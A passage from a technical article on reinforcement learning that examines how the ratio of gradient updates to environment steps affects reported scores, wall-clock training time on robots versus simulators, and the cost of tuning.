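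The scoring rule can also change the outcome, since some papers report an agent's best score during training instead of its final score. Agarwal and colleagues found that on Atari this choice changed scores by more than the gap between the agents being compared. For agents with resets, the final score also depends on how recently the last reset happened. Rybkin and colleagues excluded their DeepMind Control runs at a ratio of 8 from one analysis because returns were low just after a reset.

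### Steps, updates and elapsed time

A higher ratio can perform better when results are plotted against environment steps but worse when they are plotted against wall-clock time. The table converts the earlier example from Rybkin and colleagues' OpenAI Gym curve into time, assuming 1,000 updates a second and no overlap between acting and training.

| Measure | σ = 1 | σ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | 100,000 | 45,000 |
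| Gradient steps | 100,000 | 359,000 |
| Time on a robot, 10 steps a second | 2.8 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Time in a simulator, 5,000 steps a second | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |

The higher ratio halves the training time on the robot and triples it in the simulator. Published tests found a similar trade-off. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) compares one version of its agent at several ratios using learning curves, performance profiles and running times. Higher ratios gave better performance per environment step but took longer to run. *MATCHA* (2026) tests teams of agents that learn a model of their environment. Higher ratios also reduced the experience needed, but lower ones performed slightly better for a given training time. The paper's explanation is that a low-ratio agent trains on fresher data for the same number of updates.

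Tuning uses environment steps too. Suppose a lab already has good settings for a ratio of 1 and tries six settings at a ratio of 8, with three seeds each. Those 18 runs use about 810,000 steps, and each later run saves 55,000, so the higher ratio makes up for the steps used in tuning only after about 15 more runs. If a reasonable simulator exists, tuning in it avoids most of those steps in the real environment.
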